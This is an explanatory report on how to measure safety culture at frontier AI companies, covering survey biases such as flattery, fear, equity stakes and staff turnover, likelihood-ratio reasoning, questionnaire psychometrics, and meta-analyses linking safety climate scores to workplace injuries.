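# Measuring safety culture at AI companies when insiders say what sounds right

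## Safety culture, and what it would take to measure it

Safety culture is the set of shared values, assumptions and habits that determine how an organisation treats risk when safety conflicts with other goals. Researchers first studied it in factories and nuclear plants. Interest has since spread to AI companies, here meaning those that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Under the European Union's code of practice, such companies should foster a "healthy risk culture". According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code's examples include leaders who set the right tone and internal reporting channels that staff use and managers answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that outside auditors not only check that safety policies exist but also judge whether a company's culture leads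 staff to actively look for hidden faults.

All of this assumes that somebody can tell a good safety culture from a bad one. That is hard to do by asking, because nearly every organisation says that it takes safety seriously. *Safety Culture* (1991), a report by a panel of nuclear experts for the International Atomic Energy Agency, anticipated this problem. After describing a sound safety culture, it predicted that everyone in the industry would respond, "But this is what we do already".

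Research on ordinary companies supports the panel's view. *The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2014) found that 85% of the firms in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had a section of their website about corporate culture. The frequency and prominence of the advertised values did not correlate significantly with performance. The three economists suggested this might be because "it is easy to claim them, so everybody does". An earlier draft, *The Value of Corporate Values* (2011), also compared the advertised values with those that employees shared and found no correlation, even for managers.

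*When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, made a larger comparison. For each of nine common values, the researchers ranked companies within their industries by the value's weight in the official list, and again by how favourably employees wrote about it in reviews on the job site Glassdoor. All nine correlations between the two rankings were very weak, and four were negative. The scandal-hit firms that the researchers name include Boeing, which listed safety among its "enduring values".

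Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all publish safety frameworks, which set out the model capabilities each company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared 12 such policies and found that most had some "tone from the top" but few included a specific commitment by the leadership. The Future of Life Institute, in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), called stated commitments an unreliable proxy for practice. At Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, it saw a gap between leaders' reassuring words and the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation.

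### Culture and climate

The term "safety culture" dates from 1986, when a nuclear panel used it in its report on the Chernobyl accident without defining it. Five years later, in an IAEA report, the panel defined it as the assembly of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that gives safety overriding priority and ensures that "nuclear plant safety issues receive the attention warranted by their significance". The panel conceded that attitudes are intangible but argued that they leave tangible traces, which an assessor should use to test the underlying attitudes. An appendix therefore lists questions that call for evidence, such as how often production needs interfere with scheduled training, and whether anyone can point to a promotion that depended on the candidate's attitude to safety.

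The narrower idea of safety climate had come out of factory research a few years before. It refers to what staff perceive, at a given time, about how much their organisation really values safety. In 1980 the psychologist Dov Zohar measured it with a 40-item questionnaire he had built, which he tried in 20 industrial organisations in Israel. Workers in the same company largely agreed with one another, and companies with higher scores tended to have safety programmes that inspectors judged more effective. A company's score depended most on what workers believed their managers thought about safety and on how relevant they thought safety was to production.

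Mearns and Flin (1999), in *Assessing the state of organizational safety*, call climate a "snapshot" and culture a more complex and enduring trait. The National Safety Council, an American safety organisation, observes in a literature review that most studies meant to measure or improve safety culture have dealt with climate instead.

How much of a culture a snapshot misses depends on what culture consists of, and most of the field borrows its definition from the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein. Schein's *The Three Levels of Culture* (2010) separates what an observer can see and hear (artefacts), what members say they believe (espoused values), and what they take so much for granted that they no longer discuss it (underlying assumptions). The assumptions are the core, and they form slowly, as something a leader proposed keeps working until nobody remembers that it was ever open to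 debate. Espoused values may match the assumptions, or they may be rationalisations or hopes for the future. Schein's example is Hewlett-Packard, which espoused consensus and teamwork while engineers in its computer division discovered that getting ahead took competitiveness and politics. The IAEA's *Safety culture in nuclear installations* (2002) applies the point to safety, using the example of an organisation that espouses "safety is a priority" while its employees take risks to meet production targets.

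Schein puts both published lists of values and the climate of a group among the artefacts, which are "both easy to observe and very difficult to decipher". On this view, an assessor has to interpret a climate score and cannot simply read the culture off it. Schein's three-level model has competitors. In *Navigating The Safety Culture Construct*, Cooper (2016) reviewed thirty years of literature, weighed a version of Schein's model against two others (one of them his own), and complained that the sheer number of definitions was confusing both academics and industry. But a much weaker claim than Schein's is enough for measurement, namely that what an organisation says about safety can differ from what it does.

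### What "putting safety first" means

A company prioritises safety if safety wins when it competes with something else the company wants. *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate* (Zohar and Luria, 2005) bases its account of climate on this idea. Safety competes daily with speed and output, and employees work out which matters more by watching what managers do. They learn little from one decision, but if a supervisor tells workers to skip safety procedures whenever production falls behind schedule, they learn that production matters more, whatever is written in the company manual. In an earlier study of army field units, Zohar and Luria found that the share of conflicts between safety and the mission that a commander resolved in favour of safety predicted the unit's climate score. How consistently the commander did so predicted how much the soldiers agreed with one another.

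This suggests a testable version of the claim, which would state how often the organisation put safety first when it conflicted with speed, money or prestige, and how much it lost by doing so. Economists would call this a revealed preference, a priority inferred from choices that required giving something up. At an AI company, such a conflict might arise when testers ask for three more weeks before a launch and a competitor is about to launch first.

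The test has two weaknesses. First, it counts only conflicts that someone raised. In a company where everybody knows the answer will be no, testers stop asking for the three weeks, and the record shows few conflicts. The record may look the same in a company whose planners scheduled the three weeks from the start. Second, a bigger sacrifice is not always better evidence of good judgement. The nuclear panel's definition refers to the attention that an issue warrants, and an organisation that stopped work over every trivial worry would not meet that definition.

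### Reliability, validity and bias

A measure is reliable if repeating it under the same conditions gives much the same result. It is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Reliability is easier to show than validity and does not guarantee it. If every employee of a company has absorbed the same talking points, a survey will return nearly the same score each time, but the score will reflect the talking points rather than the company's safety culture. In Zohar's factories, the agreement among workers was evidence of reliability, and the match with the inspectors' judgement was evidence of validity. A stricter standard is predictive validity, which is how well a score forecasts a later outcome, such as an accident.

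The ways in which an answer can go wrong fit into one line:

observed answer = true value + bias + random error

Random error, from a misread question or a bad morning for example, pushes answers up as often as down, while bias pushes them in one direction. The bias that matters most here is sensitivity bias, the gap between people's answers and the truth that arises when a subject is delicate and people answer out of fear, loyalty or a wish to look good.

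Averaging more answers reduces random error but not systematic overstatement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true level of safety climate at a company is 60 on a 100-point scale, that staff overstate it by 15 points on average, and that individual answers scatter around that inflated level with a standard deviation of 20. The random error in the average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of respondents, so it is about 4 points with 25 respondents and about 1 point with 400. The larger survey gives a more precise estimate, but that estimate is still about 75 rather than 60.

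Some error that looks random does not average out across employees. The National Safety Council points out that a snapshot of the same organisation may look different depending on whether operations are on time or behind schedule. If every employee answers in the same frantic week, that week affects all their answers, and only a second survey at another time will reveal the effect.

Bias does less harm in comparisons if it is the same on both sides. If staff at every company overstate safety culture by 15 points in every survey, the ranking of companies stays correct, and so does the trend at each one. But unequal bias can reverse the ranking. Suppose company A has a true level of 60 and a bias of 10, while company B has a true level of 50 and a bias of 25. Company B then scores higher, by 75 to 70. This is plausible, since fear of speaking up would both lower the true level and raise the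 bias.

Researchers can sometimes correct for a bias that they can see. After giving up on advertised values, Guiso and colleagues turned to surveys in which employees of more than 1,000 American firms rated the integrity of their management. Higher ratings went with higher productivity and profitability. The economists worried, however, about a halo effect, in which well-paid employees may be happier and so rate everything higher, including integrity. They therefore controlled for answers to other statements that would carry the same halo but in theory had nothing to do with integrity, such as "This is a physically safe place to work", and the correlation held. This is encouraging, because employees' perceptions carried information that the companies' websites did not. But if the economists were right to worry about a halo, a general question about safety partly measures how content people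 are with their employer.

### What an observation is worth

Resignations, budgets, delayed releases and broken promises are also evidence about safety culture, but unlike staff questionnaires, they do not come as scores on a scale. Likelihood ratios make all of this evidence comparable. The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability at a company that puts safety first divided by its probability at one that does not.

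likelihood ratio = chance of the observation at a safety-first company ÷ chance of it at any other company

The new odds are the odds one gave beforehand multiplied by the ratio, so an observation with a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Someone who starts at even odds (1 to 1, or 50%) and sees something with a ratio of 4 should move to odds of 4 to 1, or 80%.

Suppose that 95% of safety-first companies make a public safety pledge, and 90% of other companies do too. Suppose also that 40% of safety-first companies make a costly delay in a given period, meaning that they hold back a product for safety reasons and lose money by it, while 10% of other companies do. The table shows what follows from these invented percentages, starting from even odds that a company is safety-first.

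| Observation | At a safety-first company | At another company | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the company is safety-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the pledge | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Makes no pledge | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Accepts the costly delay | 40% | 10% | 4 | 80% |
| Accepts no such delay | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 40% |

The pledge is almost worthless as evidence because nearly every company makes it, safety-first or not. Its absence would be more informative, but few companies omit it. The delay is informative when it happens, but most safety-first companies never make one, so its absence is only weak evidence against a company.

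Combining many pieces of weak evidence helps only modestly. Ten pledges with a likelihood ratio of 1.06 each would together raise the probability from 50% to about 63% if they were independent, but ten pledges drafted by one communications department provide evidence closer to that of a single pledge. Ratios also change with circumstances. The Future of Life Institute notes that the five American companies published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Once the law requires a document, its existence reflects the legal requirement more than the company's priorities.

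One weakness of the yardstick is that somebody has to supply the percentages. Ideally they would come from a record of many companies, some known to have put safety first and some known not to have. Without such a record they are judgements, though writing them down at least shows where two people disagree.

### Why AI companies are a hard case

No such record exists for AI companies, and compiling one would be difficult because there are very few of these companies. The Future of Life Institute graded nine in July 2026, across the United States, Europe and China. With nine companies, a correlation between a culture score and a later outcome must exceed about 0.67 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. The threshold is about 0.44 with Zohar's 20 factories and about 0.06 with the 1,000 firms in the integrity study. A moderately good measure of safety culture could therefore fail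 the test in AI because the sample is too small.

Disasters are the most natural outcome to check a score against, but they are too rare to be much use. Suppose that a careless company has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and a careful one has a 0.1% chance (again, invented figures). If a company goes ten years without a catastrophe, the likelihood ratio in favour of its being careful is about 1.09, so someone who began at even odds would end up 52% confident that it is careful. Factory workers also see injuries and may suffer them, which can correct their perceptions of safety, whereas staff at an AI company may work for years without comparable feedback on the risks that matter most.

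The teams that know most about safety decisions are often small. In a team of eight, one person's mood noticeably shifts the average survey score, and a manager who reads an anonymous complaint can probably guess who wrote it. Conflicts between safety and speed would reveal a company's priorities, but they take place in meetings and internal messages that outsiders do not see. The insiders who do see them often hold large equity stakes, which stand to lose value if the company looks reckless, so they have a reason to answer favourably. That reason is probably stronger at some companies than at others, so the bias would not cancel out even in a ranking.

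## Why staff give answers that sound right

Employees who rate a company's safety culture too highly may be lying, or they may sincerely believe their answers. The ratings may also be honest and accurately reflect the views of those who still work there, because the doubters have resigned. All three cases can produce the same survey score, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. For example, a promise of anonymity can reassure someone who is afraid to tell the truth, but it does not change what a believer says or bring back the people who left.

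### Saying it and believing it

The psychologist Delroy Paulhus distinguished two ways of giving a flattering answer in *Two-component models of socially desirable responding* (1984). In impression management, respondents knowingly give an answer more flattering than the truth to impress an audience. In self-deception, they believe the flattering answer, a form of self-presentation that *Revisiting the balanced inventory of desirable responding* calls "honest but inflated". Paulhus compared people's scores on several scales when they answered anonymously and publicly. Scores rose most in public on the scales that best captured impression management.

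Impression management and self-deception are not completely separate. Lautenschlager and Flaherty (1990), in *Computer Administration of Questions*, varied how anonymous people were and whether they answered on a computer or on paper. They expected these conditions to affect only impression management, but self-deception scores changed as well.

Paulhus's scales concern how people describe themselves, but the distinction also applies to safety surveys, which ask about an employer. An engineer who privately thinks the last launch was rushed but still agrees that "leaders here put safety first" is managing an impression. Another engineer, who has spent two years explaining to friends why the job is a responsible choice, may agree with the same statement and mean it. The first engineer's answer should depend on who might see it, so comparing a survey run by management with an anonymous one could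 reveal the distortion. The comparison would miss any distortion in the second engineer's answer, which would be the same in both surveys.

According to *Can People With Higher Versus Lower Scores on Impression Management or Self-Monitoring*, the scales psychologists have long used to measure people's tendency to flatter often fail to detect faking and partly or mostly measure personality instead. These scales use statements that few people can honestly endorse, such as "When I hear people talking privately, I avoid listening", but some people who claim to be unusually well behaved are telling the truth. Using the scores to subtract flattery from staff answers would therefore not be reliable.

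Flattering answers can also make unrelated things look related. *Are employee surveys biased?* (Keiser and Payne, 2019) cites an earlier review of workplace safety research in which 55 of 90 studies took both the supposed cause and the outcome from people's own reports. If the employees who praise their company's safety climate also fail to report their own accidents, a good climate will seem to go with few accidents even where the two are unrelated.

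### Fear, loyalty and money

*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) argues that sensitivity bias arises only under four conditions. The respondent must have in mind a person or organisation that cares about the answer, and must believe that this audience can work out the answer at least roughly. The respondent must also believe that the audience prefers a particular answer, and that giving a different one would have bad consequences for somebody. The audience may be the respondent's own conscience, so the theory also covers self-deception. The consequences may be embarrassment, loss of money or physical harm, and they may affect people other than the respondent.

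Frightened employees usually have a manager in mind when they answer. Greulich, König and Mohr (2024), in *When employees understate their stress*, studied "defensive biasing", in which staff play down problems to protect themselves from their superiors. In earlier interviews, employees had said they feared that demographic details could identify them in a supposedly anonymous survey. For the 2024 study, 200 employees imagined a survey of work stress at their own organisation. Those who felt less anonymous were more inclined to play down problems, while job insecurity and trust in the supervisor made no significant difference. Because the survey was imaginary, these results are employees' predictions of how they would answer.

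*Effects of Personalized Versus Generic Implementation of an Intra-Organizational Online Survey* (Mueller, Straatmann and colleagues, 2014) reports a field experiment in which some employees received a personal invitation with a password and others received a general invitation without one. Among the 815 participants, the type of invitation had no significant effect on the answers or on who failed to reply. But it also had no substantial effect on how anonymous people felt. The experiment therefore shows that a personal password need not alarm staff, but it provides little evidence about how staff answer once they are alarmed.

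Researchers have measured fear in one safety-critical workplace, the hospital. Castel, Ginsburg and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding nurses' and physicians' fear of repercussions for reporting errors*, analysed answers from 2,319 nurses and 386 physicians in three Canadian provinces. The survey measured fear with six statements, including "I will suffer negative consequences if I report a patient safety problem". Clinicians who saw less support for safety from their organisation's leaders and their immediate managers were more afraid. Perceived support from leaders explained 11.3% of the variation in fear among nurses and 23% among physicians, and support from immediate managers explained roughly another 4.5% in each group. Age, gender and length of service explained almost none of it.

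If the same holds elsewhere, fear distorts answers most where safety culture is worst, though the evidence for this is indirect. Fear and perceived support were measured in the same questionnaire, so a generally gloomy respondent would score badly on both. Only 28% of the staff who received the survey returned it. A nurse who expects punishment for reporting an error may also hesitate to say so on a form that arrived with a personalised letter. Castel and colleagues acknowledge the low response and the possible bias, though they expect the bias to affect the level of fear more than its relationship with leadership.

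Loyalty can lead employees to inflate their answers even when they don't feel threatened. An employee may worry that a poor score will reach the newspapers, embarrass colleagues or help a less careful competitor. Anonymity does not remove this motive, because the company's score remains visible. Loyalty probably inflates scores more on an outside survey than on an internal one, whose results stay within the company, while fear of a manager inflates scores more on the internal one. If a company scores the same on both, neither bias may be present, or the two could be about equally large.

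Equity stakes make money a stronger motive at AI companies than in most hospitals, but it is less clear that they lead staff to lie on a survey. If one of 1,000 respondents lowers their rating of the company by 20 points on a 100-point scale, the average falls by 0.02 points, which no investor would notice. Equity may have more effect on what staff sincerely believe, since it is uncomfortable to think that one's wealth depends on a reckless company. It matters more directly when criticism can be traced to a person. Departing OpenAI staff, for example, had exit terms that put their vested equity at risk if they disparaged the company.

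Some audiences prefer bad news. Safety researchers who want a larger budget have a reason to describe safety as poor, and in some teams a favourable answer would look naive. Suppose that 80 product engineers and 20 safety researchers work in the same safety climate, with a true score of 60, and that the engineers overstate it by 10 points while the researchers understate it by 10. The average is 66, only 6 points too high. But the engineers' score is 70 and the researchers' is 50, so the survey shows a 20-point gap even though both groups work in the same climate.

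### Managers who want a better score

A manager whose bonus depends on the safety climate score can raise it by making work safer, but it is usually easier to run the survey just after a popular announcement, remind staff what a low score would mean for the team, or fix only what the questionnaire covers. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. In a survey, the problem mainly affects the trend. If the score rises in the year the bonus begins, nobody can tell from the score alone how much of the rise is real. Answers to questions that don't count toward the bonus offer a partial check, because a real improvement should raise many of them too.

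Outside survey organisations can remove some of these opportunities. The Great Place to Work Institute, whose data Guiso and colleagues used for their study of integrity, compiles a list of the 100 best American employers. It surveys a random sample of at least 400 employees from each company that applies, and they reply anonymously and directly to the institute. Managers therefore cannot pick the respondents or read the forms, but they can still encourage favourable answers by telling staff how much a place on the list would help with recruitment.

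### Who is left to answer

All of the mechanisms so far change what a given person says. Selection changes who is there to say it.

Suppose a team has 100 members, 40 of whom doubt that the leadership takes safety seriously. Everyone answers the survey honestly, so it shows 40% doubters. Over the next year, 15 of the doubters leave and nobody replaces them. Everyone answers the next survey honestly too, and it shows 25 doubters out of 85, or about 29%. Confidence in the leadership appears to have risen by 11 points, although nobody changed their mind. If the company hires 15 replacements who all trust the leadership, perhaps because sceptics did not apply, the share of doubters falls further, to 25%.

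Both figures are accurate descriptions of the current staff, but the fall is not evidence that the leadership has become more trustworthy. The leadership may even have become less trustworthy, if the people who left were the ones who used to object in meetings.

Survey results depend as much on who replies as on who stays. The table starts with the 85 remaining members, 25 of whom are doubters, and varies only the response rates of doubters and non-doubters.

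| Survey of the same 85 people | Doubters who reply | Others who reply | Doubters among the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers | 25 of 25 | 60 of 60 | 29% |
| Internal survey that doubters avoid | 10 of 25 | 48 of 60 | 17% |
| Outside survey that attracts doubters | 15 of 25 | 12 of 60 | 56% |

Doubters may skip an internal survey because they fear being identified or expect nothing to change. They may answer an outside survey, run by a journalist or a researcher, because it gives them a hearing that the company does not, while contented colleagues ignore the email. A disaffected minority then looks like a majority, which biases the score downwards even though every answer is honest.

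The response rate limits how precisely a survey can measure doubt about the leadership. Suppose that 20% of those who reply express doubt. If 60% of staff replied, as in the institute's surveys, the true share of doubters lies between 12% (if all the non-respondents trust the leadership) and 52% (if none of them do). With the hospital survey's response rate of 28%, the range is about 6% to 78%. The true share is unlikely to be at either extreme, but a larger sample with the same response rate would not narrow the range.

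### What employees' answers are still worth

Employees' answers can be informative despite these distortions, as research on corporate integrity shows. After excluding non-profits and incomplete records, Guiso and colleagues had data on 679 companies and 410,521 full-time employees. They measured integrity by how far employees agreed that managers do what they say they will and that managers run the business honestly and ethically. Companies with integrity scores one standard deviation higher had, on average, market values relative to assets that were 0.19 standard deviations higher and profitability that was 0.09 standard deviations higher. These relationships are weak, and the economists say that they do not prove causation, but the values companies advertised had no relationship with either measure.

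The same data also suggest that a survey may distinguish poorly between different aspects of culture. Agreement with the two statements had a correlation of 0.91, even though one is about keeping promises and the other about ethics. Staff at an AI company might likewise give nearly the same answer about whether leaders are honest and whether those leaders would delay a launch. The companies were also self-selected, since each had applied for a place on a list of good employers. Goldman Sachs stayed among the 100 best according to its employees even after a vice president, Greg Smith, resigned and wrote in the New York Times that its culture had almost vanished. We can't tell from the score whether Smith was unrepresentative or the survey missed what he saw.

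The comparison of official values and employee reviews in MIT Sloan Management Review used a differently selected group, people who chose to write on Glassdoor. It covered 1.2 million of their reviews, and Glassdoor (2019) says companies cannot remove critical ones. The researchers gave each official value less weight the more values a company listed, so innovation counted for 25% at Charles Schwab, which listed four, and 5% at Quicken Loans, which listed 19. To score what employees thought of a value, they took the reviews that mentioned it and calculated the share that described it favourably, which leaves out everyone who did not mention it.

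The researchers concluded that official and actual values were uncorrelated. That slightly overstates their result, because a note to the article reports statistically significant, though very weak, correlations for agility, innovation and respect. The institute invited employees at random, while Glassdoor's reviewers volunteered, yet neither group's views closely matched the official values. The mismatch is therefore unlikely to be due only to who responded.

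### How large the bias usually is

Staff have many reasons to shade their answers, but it doesn't follow that nearly all of them do. Blair and colleagues used 30 years of list experiments to estimate how far people shade their answers to sensitive questions. In a list experiment, one random group sees several harmless statements and reports only how many apply, while another sees the same list plus a sensitive statement. The difference between the average counts estimates the share of people the sensitive statement applies to, without any individual admitting to it. Comparing this share with the answers to a direct question gives an estimate of the bias.

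The analysis covered 264 experiments, mostly on political and social topics. In the 196 where researchers had expected people to conceal something, direct questions understated it by an average of 3.5 percentage points, as the three political scientists' *Errata* confirms. In the 68 where researchers had expected exaggeration, the average overstatement was 12 points. Questions about racial and religious prejudice showed almost no bias, which surprised the authors. The largest average bias, 14 points, was for professed support for authoritarian regimes.

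Support for a regime is probably the closest of these topics to a staff survey, because respondents are judging an organisation that has power over them. But an employer's power is far milder, and none of the four topics that Blair and colleagues analysed separately was workplace safety. List experiments are also about 14 times noisier than direct questions, and for most topics nobody knows the true figure. Blair and colleagues therefore claim only to rule out average biases of 10 to 15 points in most cases, not to show that there is no bias. Bias also varies widely between settings. Where researchers expect exaggeration, the analysis predicts a true bias anywhere from 13 points in the opposite direction to 36 points in the expected one.

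A modest bias in the total can still mean that many of the people with something to hide are hiding it. When people exaggerate their approval, the size of the bias is

bias = share who do not approve × share of those who say that they do

Suppose that 90% of a company's staff say its leaders put safety first, and that this overstates the truth by the average of 12 points. Then 78% believe it and 22% do not, and more than half of those doubters (12 of 22) gave a false answer. Accepting the 90% would therefore miss most of the doubters. But 78 of the 90 favourable answers, or 87%, were sincere, so dismissing them all would discard mostly honest answers. If the bias were 36 points, the upper end of the predicted range, only 54% would believe that leaders put safety first, but most of the favourable answers would still be sincere.

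## Safety climate questionnaires and how well they predict accidents

Even sincere answers are of little use if staff perceptions are unrelated to accidents. Safety climate questionnaires offer the best evidence on this relationship, because researchers have spent decades comparing their scores with injury and incident records, mostly in heavy industry and hospitals. The value of these comparisons depends partly on how the researchers turned the answers into scores.

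### From statements to a score

A safety climate questionnaire is a list of statements, called items, that respondents rate on a scale of agreement. On a five-point scale, "strongly disagree" counts as 1 and "strongly agree" as 5. Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010, *Leading and lagging*) surveyed a chemical manufacturer using items such as "We do a good job of routine housekeeping at this site". One of the best-known questionnaires, the Nordic Occupational Safety Climate Questionnaire (NOSACQ-50), has 50 items covering seven dimensions and a four-point scale with no neutral answer. Respondents rate, for example, whether management places safety before production and whether managers look the other way when somebody is careless. Agreement with the second item indicates a poorer safety climate, so the scorer reverses its numbers before averaging.

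Designers group items using factor analysis, which looks for sets of items whose answers rise and fall together across respondents. For example, people who think that managers fix hazards promptly may also tend to think that managers listen to warnings, while their opinion of the training varies independently. The analysis would then put the first two items on one factor and training on another. Designers use exploratory factor analysis to infer the number of factors from the data, and confirmatory factor analysis to test how well the answers fit a structure they specified in advance.

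Cronbach's alpha summarises how closely a set of items hangs together. If the items have equal variances, it depends only on their number, k, and on the average correlation between them, r:

alpha = (k × r) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Researchers commonly accept alpha values above 0.7. With an average correlation of 0.3, five items give an alpha of 0.68 and fifty items give 0.96, so a long questionnaire looks consistent even if its items are only loosely related. A high alpha also doesn't show that the items measure a single thing. For example, a questionnaire might have five items about managers and five about equipment, with answers that correlate at 0.6 within each set and not at all between the sets. The average correlation across all 45 pairs of items is then 0.27, which gives an alpha of 0.78 even though the questionnaire measures two unrelated things.

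Because a climate is something that people share, researchers then average the individual scores across a team, a site or a company. First they check that the members agree enough for an average to describe them. The usual check is the within-group agreement index:

r_wg = 1 − (observed variance ÷ variance expected from random answers)

If people chose each of the five points equally often, the variance would be (5² − 1) ÷ 12, which is 2. Perfect agreement gives an index of 1, and answers as scattered as random ones give 0. By convention, 0.7 counts as enough agreement. The table shows the index for three invented teams of ten people answering a single item.

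| Team | Answers | Average | Observed variance | r_wg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | two 3s, six 4s, two 5s | 4.0 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| B | five 3s, five 5s | 4.0 | 1.11 | 0.44 |
| C | five 4s, five 5s | 4.5 | 0.28 | 0.86 |

Teams A and B have the same average, but B is split between five enthusiasts and five people who would not commit themselves, so its average represents neither group. Team C shows the most agreement, but its members could have produced these answers by ignoring the item and choosing at random between "agree" and "strongly agree". The index is based on the assumption that people who answer at random use the whole scale. If everyone knows which answers sound right, they may use only the top of the scale, and the index will be high even if their perceptions differ.

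Some designers replace the agreement scale with descriptions, which makes the flattering answer harder to spot. Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022), in *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, used this format with a helicopter squadron of the Dutch air force. Each of their 28 questions had five descriptions of working life, randomly ordered and worded as neutrally as possible. The descriptions matched the five rungs of a maturity "ladder", from "pathological" at the bottom to "generative" at the top. The researchers looked at which description most respondents chose for each question, because they regarded culture as what the majority shares. Respondents who gave feedback had needed about 40 minutes on average, which is a long time for busy staff.

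Regulators also build such questionnaires. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Congress passed a law in 2020 that led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, to develop one. *The Development and Implementation of a Safety Culture Survey* (Worthington, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a novel survey for assessing safety culture "in the regulatory environment". A separate FAA questionnaire asks aircraft maintenance staff how they perceive safety at work. Its introduction promises confidentiality and says they may skip items or stop at any time. These terms protect respondents but also make it easy for staff with doubts to drop out.

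### How well researchers have checked the instruments

There is little evidence that many of the questionnaires in use measure what their designers intended. *Determinants of Safety Climate in Industrial Settings* (da Silva, Bornia and colleagues, 2026) is a systematic review of 27 studies that developed or used a safety climate questionnaire, mostly in industry. The reviewers graded each study's methods with COSMIN, a standard set of criteria for research on measurement. They rated four studies "very good", three "adequate" and 20 "inadequate".

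All 27 studies reported internal consistency, usually as Cronbach's alpha. In many of them, however, nobody had confirmed the factor structure, so a good alpha could conceal unrelated sets of items, such as some about managers and others about equipment. Only a few studies compared scores with safety outcomes. Few tested whether the items work the same way for different groups of workers, which matters for ranking companies.

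The grades make the field look somewhat worse than it is. The reviewers graded studies rather than questionnaires, and they marked a study down if it applied an established questionnaire without testing it again. The original NOSACQ-50 study was among the four best, but they rated several later studies that used the questionnaire "inadequate". They gave the same rating to Zohar's pioneering 1980 study, which relied on exploratory analysis, and they acknowledge that they held older work to modern standards.

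Later versions of NOSACQ-50 show why repeated testing matters. The original has 50 items in seven dimensions. A version for Iranian steelworkers has 48 items in six dimensions, and one for Thai hospitals and businesses has 42 items in five. If answers group differently in different workforces, a gap between two companies' scores may reflect how their staff read the items as well as how safe they think the company is.

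### Whether better scores go with fewer injuries

A questionnaire with an untested structure might still predict accidents, which matters more to most users. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) averaged the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis. A negative correlation means that a better climate goes with fewer injuries. Across 27 samples of individual workers, the correlation between a person's view of the climate and that person's accidents and injuries was only −0.14. Across 13 samples of groups, such as work teams or plants, it was −0.39.

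Group scores predict accidents better than individual scores, partly because averaging evens out some of the respondents' quirks. Luck also affects the accident record of a team of fifty less than that of one worker, since a careful worker may slip on a wet floor while a careless one gets through the year unhurt. Questionnaire results are therefore best read by team or site, with little weight given to any one person's score.

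A correlation of −0.39 is modest evidence on the scale used earlier. If scores and injury rates both followed a bell curve, a group with an above-average climate score would have a 63% chance of a below-average injury rate, compared with 50% for a group picked at random. The likelihood ratio is about 1.7, so a good score is stronger evidence than a public pledge, but a single one should shift a reader's view only slightly.

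In the group data, the correlation between safety climate and injuries was −0.42 when injuries were taken from medical or official records and −0.21 when workers reported their own, though only two samples used self-reports. These results give little support to the worry, raised earlier, that such correlations arise only because workers who praise the climate fail to report their own injuries.

Official injury records are also incomplete. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, a meta-analysis published a year later, Beus, Payne and colleagues cite a government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of American workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline. If workers hide more injuries where the climate is worse, the records make bad workplaces look safer than they are, and the true correlation between climate and injuries is stronger than the measured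 one.

### Injuries also change the score

Most of the studies that Christian and colleagues pooled were concurrent, meaning researchers collected climate scores and injury data at about the same time, often after the injuries had happened. These studies can't show that a poor climate leads to injuries, because an injury may also lower people's opinion of the climate. Beus and colleagues therefore separated studies that measured climate first from studies in which the injuries came first.

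| What the researchers compared | Order | Samples | Correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual perceptions and injuries (Christian and colleagues) | mostly concurrent | 27 (27,639 people) | −0.14 | 2% |
| Group climate and injuries (Christian and colleagues) | mostly concurrent | 13 (421 groups) | −0.39 | 15% |
| Group climate and injuries (Beus and colleagues) | climate first | 11 (448 groups) | −0.24 | 6% |
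| Group climate and injuries (Beus and colleagues) | injuries first | 10 (251 groups) | −0.29 | 8% |

Injuries predicted the climate score slightly better than the climate score predicted injuries. Beus and colleagues call the difference "very small", and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. An earlier meta-analysis, which mixed individual and group data, found the reverse, with a stronger link when climate came first (−0.33) than when injuries did (−0.22).

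The choice of items may account for part of the gap. Many questionnaires include items on how dangerous the job is. Beus and colleagues regard these as contamination, since offshore drilling is dangerous however well the company manages it. Workers who have just seen a colleague hurt will naturally rate the job as more dangerous. In group studies where injuries came before the climate survey, 28% of the items were contaminated on average, compared with 4% where the survey came first. The data suggest that climate and injuries influence each other about equally, but because of this difference in contamination, they don't establish that injuries are the better predictor.

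This makes any survey taken after a scandal hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies would both have scored 65 out of 100 in January. In March one of them has a serious accident. Its managers' priorities stay the same, but staff now judge the past year more harshly, and in May the company scores 55 while the other still scores 65. Anyone who compares the May scores with the accident record will conclude that low scores go with accidents, but the January scores would have been identical and so could not have predicted which company would have one.

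The lower score after an accident may well be the more accurate one, because staff learned something about their employer from the accident. But it mostly repeats what the public already knows. A rise the following year could come from reforms or from fading memories. Memories may fade slowly, though, since Beus and colleagues found that the correlation between past injuries and climate was no weaker in studies that counted injuries over longer periods. A company that keeps its accidents secret from most of its own staff avoids the drop in its score.

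Climate scores seem to predict injuries less well as time passes. In the studies that measured climate first, the correlation was weaker when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, and the length of the period accounted for 39% of the variation between results. The finding is tentative because it rests on only 11 studies, but the average period was just over nine months, so a score from two years ago deserves little weight.

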